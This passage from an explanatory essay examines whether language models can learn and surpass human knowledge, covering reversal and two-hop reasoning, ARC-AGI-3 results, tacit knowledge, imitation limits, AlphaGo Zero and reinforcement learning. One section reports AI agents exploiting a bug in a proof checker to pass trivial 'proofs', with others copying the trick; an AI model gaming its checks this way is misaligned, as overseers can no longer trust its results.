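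Developers can reduce the problem by including facts in both orders in the training data. In a Google DeepMind study, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) put training documents in a model's prompt and had it write out their implications. Adding those implications to the training data made the model better at reversals. Reasoning before answering can sometimes help too, if the model lists likely candidates and checks each one in the direction it learned. But in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models scored almost zero on reverse searches, whatever the prompt. Web search avoids the problem for published facts because a search engine can find a page by any of the words on it.

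### Two facts learned separately

To answer "What is the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?", a model has to combine two facts, that Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's calling code is +52. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) tested versions of GPT-3 on thousands of questions like this. Even when a model could answer both parts separately, it got the combined question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Larger models got more of the individual facts right but were not much better at combining them.

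A model might also have seen the answer to a two-step question in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) ruled this out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by using invented facts, such as who someone married and where the spouse was born. They trained models, including GPT-4o, on the two facts in separate documents, then asked where the person's spouse was born. Models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance. They could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step, and they sometimes succeeded without writing it out when one of the facts was a real one learned in pretraining.

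Writing down the spouse's name helps because a model passes information through its layers in order, from first to last. If it answers at once and identifies the spouse only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that store where the spouse was born. Once it writes the name, the name goes back in at the first layer, and the model can look up the birthplace normally.

More recent models have improved even without written reasoning. In a post published in January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported asking models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60 per cent of two-step questions right and 34 per cent of three-step questions. The questions used familiar facts, so the results don't contradict those for invented facts. Most leading models now reason in writing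 before they answer, which removes much of the difficulty of answering a question someone has asked. It helps less with discovery, where the model has to think of the question itself.

### Connecting the dots across documents

The reversal and two-step experiments tested models on individual facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could work out something that no single training document revealed. They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a place identified only by a code number. The place was Paris, but no document said so. A trained model could often name the city and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there, without seeing the documents again or writing out any reasoning.

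In another task, each document gave only one input and output of an unnamed mathematical function. Afterwards, the models could sometimes write down the function's definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable and often failed on more complicated patterns.

These results support the argument from breadth more than the reversal curse does, because they show that models can combine scattered evidence during training without being asked to. But the models were trained on many documents about the same hidden city, each pointing to the same answer. A discovery like Swanson's depends on a handful of articles with no shared identifier like the city's code number, so training gives a model much less basis for linking them.

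### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high scores on known tasks are weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how different the new tasks are. Two people may play a song on the piano equally well, but if one learned it in an afternoon and the other needed a year, they differ in the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

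He designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, that requires very little knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solvers need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist, so knowing law or organic chemistry doesn't help.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and their score depends partly on how many actions they need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games. In its paper introducing the test, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%.

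### The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, gives the model much more memory by also preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
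|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. OpenAI found this low score puzzling in a model that had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and tripled it by letting the model keep its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best Standard score.

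ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its notes, using a compact code it had made up.

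These results are hard to explain if models only recall what they have read. ARC Prize kept the scored games from general release, and a player has to discover each game's rules by acting. Astra may have practised on similar games in training, which would make its learning less impressive by Chollet's standard, but it could not have got the rules of a new game from stored solutions. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the record depended on OpenAI's own harness. That is a good reason to use 62.7 per cent when comparing developers. It is weaker support for the view that models only recall, because the adapter helped Astra remember its own play but did not give it the answers. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

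Astra learned the games from information it was given, and models also had no trouble with reversed facts when they were given the information. In the older experiments, models struggled to use what they had absorbed during training. A system can therefore be good at learning something new while still making poor use of the knowledge in its weights.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. Success on hard tests also does not guarantee reliability on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions.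 Across all the models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

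## What do people know that was never written down?

Exams can test only recorded knowledge, because somebody has to write down every question and its answer. If people also know a great deal that nobody has recorded, a system could answer every question in Humanity's Last Exam and still lack much of "all human knowledge". How much this matters depends on why the knowledge is unrecorded. Writing it down should close the gap if people just haven't bothered to, but if nobody can, more reading won't help, though a machine might still acquire the knowledge another way.

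### Polanyi's cyclist

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. His standard example is cycling. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that cyclists know how to stay upright but usually can't explain how, and some have a completely wrong theory of it. He thought this was because they attend to the ride as a whole and only rely on the small movements that make it up. If they turned their full attention to those movements, they would spoil the ride, much as a batsman misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead of the ball.

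Polanyi thought expert judgement works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students still have to learn to recognise them at the bedside. Most people can pick out a friend at a glance, yet any description they gave of the friend's face would probably fit millions of other people.

Polanyi thought that studying motion, for example by filming the cyclist, could identify some of the movements and help with training. But he thought such studies would always be incomplete, because someone who has learned each movement separately must still discover how to coordinate them. Similarly, a teacher's instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the words leave out. Polanyi therefore saw the limit as partly one of principle, because no set of instructions could be complete.

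However, his argument is about what people can tell, and a machine can learn without being told. Face-recognition software learns from photographs, although nobody has listed the features that make each face distinctive. Polanyi described an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock after the right syllables, but when asked which ones, they named the wrong ones. A record of their reactions would have been a better guide to what they knew than their answers. So Polanyi gives good reason to doubt that a system could learn everything from books, but it might learn much of the rest from recordings of people at work.

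### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists pass on a new technique. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The following year, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people changing jobs. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of another laboratory's laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

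Scientists withheld some of the missing information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never gives enough detail for others to do it themselves. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

In other cases the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory gave the impression that the laser's electrodes needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one made a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

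Collins didn't claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. Some later articles were much more detailed, and one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. But the American laboratory that decided to follow that article began by phoning its authors.

Collins revisited the study decades later in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* and divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. He thinks people could in principle make two of them explicit. One is "relational" knowledge, which is tacit for no deep reason, for example because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what another person needs to hear. The other is "somatic" knowledge, which is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, so the obstacle was mainly a lack of effort or willingness.

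The third kind, "collective" knowledge, comes from living in a society, and Collins sees no way to make it explicit with anything like present methods. He agrees that machines can do much of a master baker's work, but he thinks they can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be, because that depends on what people in that society accept. Similarly, everyone involved in a martial arts bout understands that hitting the opponent with a baseball bat wouldn't count as winning.

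Language models are a problem for the idea that machines can't have collective knowledge. Nobody has written out all the rules of polite conversation, yet the models have learned from examples to follow most of them. They are at more of a disadvantage with local or changing customs, because there may be little or no text about them.

### Hayek's half-empty ships

The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote about knowledge that is often easy to put into words. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning of the economy. He granted that a committee of experts might assemble the best scientific knowledge, but pointed out that people also need to know about particular times and places. A shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty, and a factory benefits when someone knows that a particular machine is standing idle.

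Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it soon goes out of date. Planners would see it only as statistics, which leave out the details that matter for a decision. Hayek thought prices make much better use of it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

He wrote that nobody can ever give all this information to a single mind, but he also called it "just conceptually possible" that one mind with all the information could reach the same solution as the market. The limit he described is practical, though no amount of reading would remove it. A system would need constant news from ships, factories and shops, and the people there would have to be willing to share it. AI systems connected to company records could collect much more of this information than a planning office could in 1945, but they still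 couldn't collect preferences that people form only when faced with a choice.

### Lee's argument about superintelligence

The journalist Timothy B. Lee draws on Hayek in his late 2023 Understanding AI article, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He thinks the success of chess programs has misled people. Chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a program stronger. But Lee argues that for most important work, such as translating a document or running an organisation, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power.

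Lee adds that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't be switched from one task to another. The same chips can run a chess program or design a rocket, but knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design rockets. Much valuable knowledge is also in people's heads or in private databases. Lee therefore expected that no single AI would be best at everything. Rocket companies, or their partners, would have the best AI for designing rockets, and chip companies would have the best for designing chips.

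Lee is right that one kind of knowledge is usually a poor substitute for another, but a single system can have both. A person who spends ten years on French literature has ten fewer years for rockets, while a large model can be trained on both. Since 2023, the same general-purpose models have scored highly on exams in many subjects, which is evidence against his prediction for recorded knowledge.

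His point about private knowledge has held up better. A general model can't learn from a rocket company's test records unless the company shares them. The company might let the model read the records when working on company projects but forbid the developer to train on them. The model would then design rockets better inside that company than anywhere else.

Lee also doubts that reading can take a system far beyond human experts. If a physics student reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks, another 180 will mostly repeat what she knows. Further progress often needs trial and error in the physical world, as when Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb.

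### Turning practice into data

The usual reply to these arguments is that tacit knowledge is steadily becoming data. Cameras can film skilled people's hands, and sensors can measure force or temperature. Office software keeps emails, early drafts and records of who approved what. Millions of people describe problems at work to chatbots, many of which they would not otherwise have written down. None of this requires experts to explain their skills, so it avoids much of Polanyi's problem. Some of it also arrives quickly enough to help with Hayek's.

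Several systems already work this way. The South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026) describes LabOS, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford trained on more than 240 first-person videos of laboratory work. A scientist wears glasses with a camera, and the system displays a warning when it predicts a mistake. One of its developers says he couldn't tell novices' results from those of an experienced researcher, though he is judging his own system. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes an AI agent that collects files from a scientist's email and searches electronic lab notebooks.

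Robots can avoid some of the problem because their movements are already recorded as instructions. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory. The project produced about 150,000 data points in six months. People still chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials.

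So far, AI seems to be much more useful for documents than for hands-on laboratory work. R&D World cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 1 per cent saw it delivering value at the laboratory bench.

Recordings also have gaps. A video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, and an email may announce a decision but leave out the corridor conversation in which two people made it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a machine may never come back to say whether the advice worked. Owners can also refuse access, even to published work. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie reports that a neuroscientist who tried Anthropic's research assistant said it couldn't read papers behind paywalls.

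### A trial with novices in a laboratory

If written expertise were enough for practical work, novices with good access to it should do well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help untrained people acquire skills that someone might misuse.

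The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone, without an instructor, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

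The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in the study and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it somewhat. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

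The low success rate in both groups is at least as relevant to unwritten knowledge as the difference between them. All 153 participants had the internet, with its textbooks, articles and videos, but 144 didn't complete the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work gave them something that text did not.

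But tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and 25 people were counted as failures because they dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers had expected another task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the participants succeeded even without AI.

Novices have done much better when the work can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used written and computer-based biology tasks, novices with access to language models were roughly four times as accurate as those without.

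Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks that the UK government said would previously have been out of their reach. This is more optimistic than the trial supports, but the two findings don't directly conflict, because some novices can succeed with AI even if the average benefit is small.

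Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, so the models it tested are now more than a year old. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), noted that four new leading models came out during the trial and recommended a new trial about every six months. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

### Learning on the job

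A new employee may have an excellent degree and still be of little use for the first few weeks. She has to learn which supplier always delivers late, which of the two approval forms people read, and that her manager means no when he calls a plan "interesting". Her colleagues haven't written these things down, mostly because they no longer notice that they know them. Some will have changed by next year anyway. Hayek observed that people spend a large part of their working lives learning particular jobs after their theoretical training.

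She learns by watching, asking and making mistakes. A language model normally can't learn in quite the same way, because its weights stay fixed after release. Developers can train it further on a company's records, but training is a poor way to teach a fact that appears in only one email, because models retain little of what rarely appears in their training data. Lee similarly says that a model often needs thousands of documents on a topic before it starts to understand it.

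Current systems therefore depend mostly on searching records and keeping notes. This worked well for GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but few jobs have such fixed rules and clear goals. An employee who offends a customer may not find out for months, and may never learn why the customer stopped ordering.

A system that keeps its experience only as written notes also runs into Polanyi's problem, because it loses whatever it can't put into words. After a year, an employee has habits and a feel for the work that she couldn't explain to her replacement.

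## Can a system trained on human work surpass the people who produced it?

Even if a system used books, recordings and practice to learn everything people know, including what they never wrote down, it might still be no better than they are at any one task. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person would write next, including any mistakes the person would make. For example, a model that perfectly copied the members of a chess club would play about as well as they do.

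Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a simple version of this imitation ceiling. Several experts answer the same questions, and a model with unlimited training data learns how often they give each answer. The model then draws its own answers at random from what it has learned, which amounts to picking one of the experts for each question and copying that person. If there are k experts and R is an average score, then

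$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

In the proof, the model can't beat the best expert because its expected score is an average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random from its predictions and gets no feedback on which answers were right, but developers can change both of these conditions.

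### Averaging out errors

Suppose that 101 judges answer yes-or-no questions and that each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}(0.6)^{j}(0.4)^{101-j}\approx 0.98$$

About 61 of them are right on a typical question, and the number rarely drops as low as 50. A group of mediocre judges can therefore be far more reliable than any of its members.

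Shared errors limit the gain from majority voting. Suppose a mistake in a standard textbook misleads every judge on 30 per cent of the questions, and each judge is right about 86 per cent of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right about 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority gets nearly all of the unaffected questions right and all of the others wrong, so it can't do better than 70 per cent however many judges vote. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A vote among them would have confirmed the error. Laboratory work in the 1980s corrected it by showing that a bacterium causes most ulcers.

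Because a language model has learned from many people, it can combine their choices in something like a vote. Users can adjust its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a chess position, and the rest are split among several bad moves, none chosen by more than 15 per cent. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one.

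Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small models on the moves as plain text, without giving them the rules or the board. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near zero |
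|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no better than the best players it learned from |

Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95 per cent, so the first model was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably those where a weak player makes a losing mistake.

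Zhang and colleagues connect the third model's failure with a lack of variety in its training games, since a vote can only cancel errors that differ from player to player. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so even the strongest players in the experiment were ordinary amateurs. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a model could surpass grandmasters by averaging their games.

### Pooling the knowledge of specialists

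Low temperature can also combine people who know different things. Suppose a cardiologist is always right about hearts and guesses about skin, a dermatologist does the opposite, and every question has ten possible answers. Each answers 55 per cent of an even mix of heart and skin questions correctly. A model trained equally on both gives the correct answer to a heart question a probability of 55 per cent, because the cardiologist always chooses it and the dermatologist chooses it one time in ten. Each wrong answer gets 5 per cent. At a temperature near zero, the model answers every question correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

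*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this "skill selection" and notes that it works only if experts mostly write about what they know. Otherwise, a model might learn medicine from confident people with no training, who can easily outnumber doctors. The paper also describes "skill generalization", in which a model learns to chain facts from different experts because its training data includes enough examples of such chains.

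These two mechanisms could produce the all-round expert central to the argument from breadth. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* leaves out skill discovery, its term for gaining an ability that none of the experts had.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

In a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argued that the idea that imitation limits a model to human ability misunderstands the training task. He imagined a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The author might choose 53 and 71 and multiply them to get 3,763. A model reads the page from left to right, so it has to factorise 3,763 to predict the primes. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to predict them from their product.

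Ordinary text has the same property. A chemist writes a results section by recording what happened in the flask, but a model that hasn't seen the results can predict them only if it has learned a lot of chemistry. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement past the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

However, training a model on a task with no upper limit doesn't guarantee that its abilities will be unlimited. No realistic amount of training on web pages will teach a model to factorise enormous numbers. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* observes that people are predictors too, since at one level of description a brain predicts what its senses will deliver next. That task isn't capped at human intelligence either, yet human abilities are limited.

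What a model writes can also differ from what it can work out. One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses the idea of a language model as a "simulator", which produces text by sampling from its own predictions one step at a time, so its output follows the patterns of the training text, including the mistakes. To predict a weak chess player's next move, a model might need to identify the best move and why the player will overlook it, but it would then output the blunder. Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to think pretraining could build more ability than the training text shows, but bringing out that ability may require another kind of training.

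### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games and started from random play.

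AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, a search explores how the game might continue after each suggestion, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner, so the next search starts from better suggestions. After three days and nearly five million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

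Silver's team also trained a similar network purely to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, yet AlphaGo Zero could beat it after training for less than a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences and later came to prefer some that professionals did not normally play. It was slow to master "ladders", a pattern of capture that human beginners learn early, so it doesn't seem to have gained the same knowledge in the way humans do.

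Go suits this method unusually well. A computer can play millions of games cheaply, the rules never change, and nobody can dispute who won. A program that learned medicine the same way would have to treat millions of patients at random.

### Running out of human text

Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI more generally will have to move from human data to learning from the consequences of its own actions. One reason is that the most useful human data is running out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human-written text was about 300 trillion word fragments, roughly 20 times what Meta used to train Llama 3. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate.

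Text written by models is plentiful, but training on it carelessly makes models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on text from an earlier version of itself and repeated the process several times. Unusual material disappeared first, and then the text degenerated. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

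Selecting a model's best outputs can produce training data that is better than its average work. If a model writes a thousand solutions to a problem and a checking program keeps the ten correct ones, training on those ten should improve the model. Genewein and colleagues compare this with the way AlphaZero learned from its own searches. They think that generated data, simulations and interaction with the world might allow progress to continue despite the data shortage, though more slowly.

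Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using software that checks every step. They also warn against relying on experts to judge an action before anyone sees its effects. If chefs rate cake recipes by reading them, a model can learn only what chefs already appreciate. If people bake the cakes, eat them and report back, they might favour a recipe that every chef would have rejected.

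### When the check is wrong

A system that learns from results learns whatever its scoring procedure rewards. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly copied the trick, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Training the next model on those "proofs" would have made it better at exploiting the bug but not at mathematics.

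Human reviewers can catch such tricks while they still understand the work. Genewein and colleagues expect this to get harder once systems exceed human ability, because nobody will have a better solution to compare with the system's. Even in mathematics and programming, where software can check the work, someone has to make sure that the formal statement matches what was intended. History, management and most of medicine have no software that can check the work.

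### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Learning from results takes a system past its sources only if it produces abilities that pretraining did not supply. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether it does. Yue's team compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when each model had dozens or hundreds of attempts.

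To see how this can happen, take a problem that the original model solves on 2 per cent of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 128 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{128} \approx 0.92$$

Reinforcement learning might raise a model's success rate on a single attempt to 60 per cent, a large practical gain, without enabling it to solve any new problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that it mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, while reducing the variety of what they tried.

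In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt, and it gained most where the original had been weakest. Also in 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model went on to solve longer combinations that it had never practised. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. This is encouraging evidence for the argument from breadth, which requires combining known parts, though the parts here were tiny and a program could check every answer.

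All of these experiments used small models. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, much of which is reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Results from a short course of reinforcement learning in 2025 may be weak evidence about training on that scale.

The distinction between adding an ability and sharpening one is also partly a matter of degree. A program that plays Go at random could, by extreme luck, play a perfect game. AlphaGo Zero's training could therefore be described as only making good moves more likely, but nobody would say that the random program could already play Go. A solution that a model finds once in a billion attempts is new for practical purposes, unless someone can run that many attempts and easily recognise the right one.

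### The abstraction barrier

The rules of Go define the board, the pieces and what counts as winning, but scientists often have to decide which concepts to use to describe a problem. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond the concepts people have already formed. They call this the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner.

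They ask the reader to imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism, could reason its way to general relativity, still less to quantum mechanics. Today's models inherit concepts such as force and causality from text. People drew those concepts from experience over thousands of years, by proposing ideas about the world and testing them. If the hypothesis is right, the rapid rise in test scores reflects models mastering what people already understand, and scores might level off near the limit of that understanding. A system could then surpass people only in speed and memory.

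Lerchner expects a barrier for a philosophical reason. He argues that computation by itself only manipulates symbols, and that some agent with experience must first connect the symbols to physical reality. Many researchers would reject that premise, but the practical worry doesn't depend on it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, followed by logical deduction. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered detecting patterns and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but lack a mechanism for the jump. General relativity is his main example because Einstein had too little data to find it by summarising measurements. Apart from a slight deviation of Mercury's orbit from Newton's predictions, hardly any observation pointed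 towards a new theory of gravity.

The pre-Newtonian thought experiment is less decisive than it seems. No person in 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and instruments, and nobody could have deduced how electric currents behave from books written before anyone had produced a current. If the imagined model failed, we wouldn't know whether it lacked the ability to form concepts or just the necessary measurements. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the single step from the knowledge available to Newton to his discoveries.

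Existing concepts can also lead further than their inventors expect. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses Einstein as the example. In 1917 he found that his equations did not allow a static universe containing matter, so he added a term to force one. Twelve years later Edwin Hubble established that light from distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, as the original equations predict for an expanding universe. A system confined to human concepts could therefore outdo people by working out consequences that they missed or refused to believe, though it would need something more to write the equations in the first place.

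AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample to the barrier hypothesis, since it learned for itself what makes a position strong. A defender can reply that Google DeepMind had already turned the game into symbols. Genewein and colleagues suggest that overcoming the barrier may require systems that form concepts directly from raw sensor data and test them by acting in the world. Such systems would have to wait for experiments to finish, as human scientists do. Genewein and colleagues also treat the barrier as an open question, and think large groups of AI systems might surpass people even if no single system could.

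### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing this by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for scientific breakthroughs more generally.

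A cut-off of 1911 makes the task much easier than the pre-Newtonian version. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1907 he had the idea that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, which became the starting point of general relativity. The system would have all of this if its training text included German physics journals.

Several groups have now trained models on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from English text published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built the smaller TypewriterLM from books, parliamentary debates, court records and scientific papers. They compared several historical models with a modern one on school science questions, where guessing gives about 25 per cent:

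| Model | Training text | Parameters | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

Some of the questions probably rely on later science, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. But we shouldn't expect a model that barely beats guessing on hard school questions to discover general relativity, and its failure to do so wouldn't be evidence of a ceiling on what systems trained on human work can achieve.

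These models are weak mainly because old text is scarce and its digital copies are full of errors. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion word fragments, less than half a per cent of the amount used to train Llama 3. The errors come from the software that converts scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on the software's raw output achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

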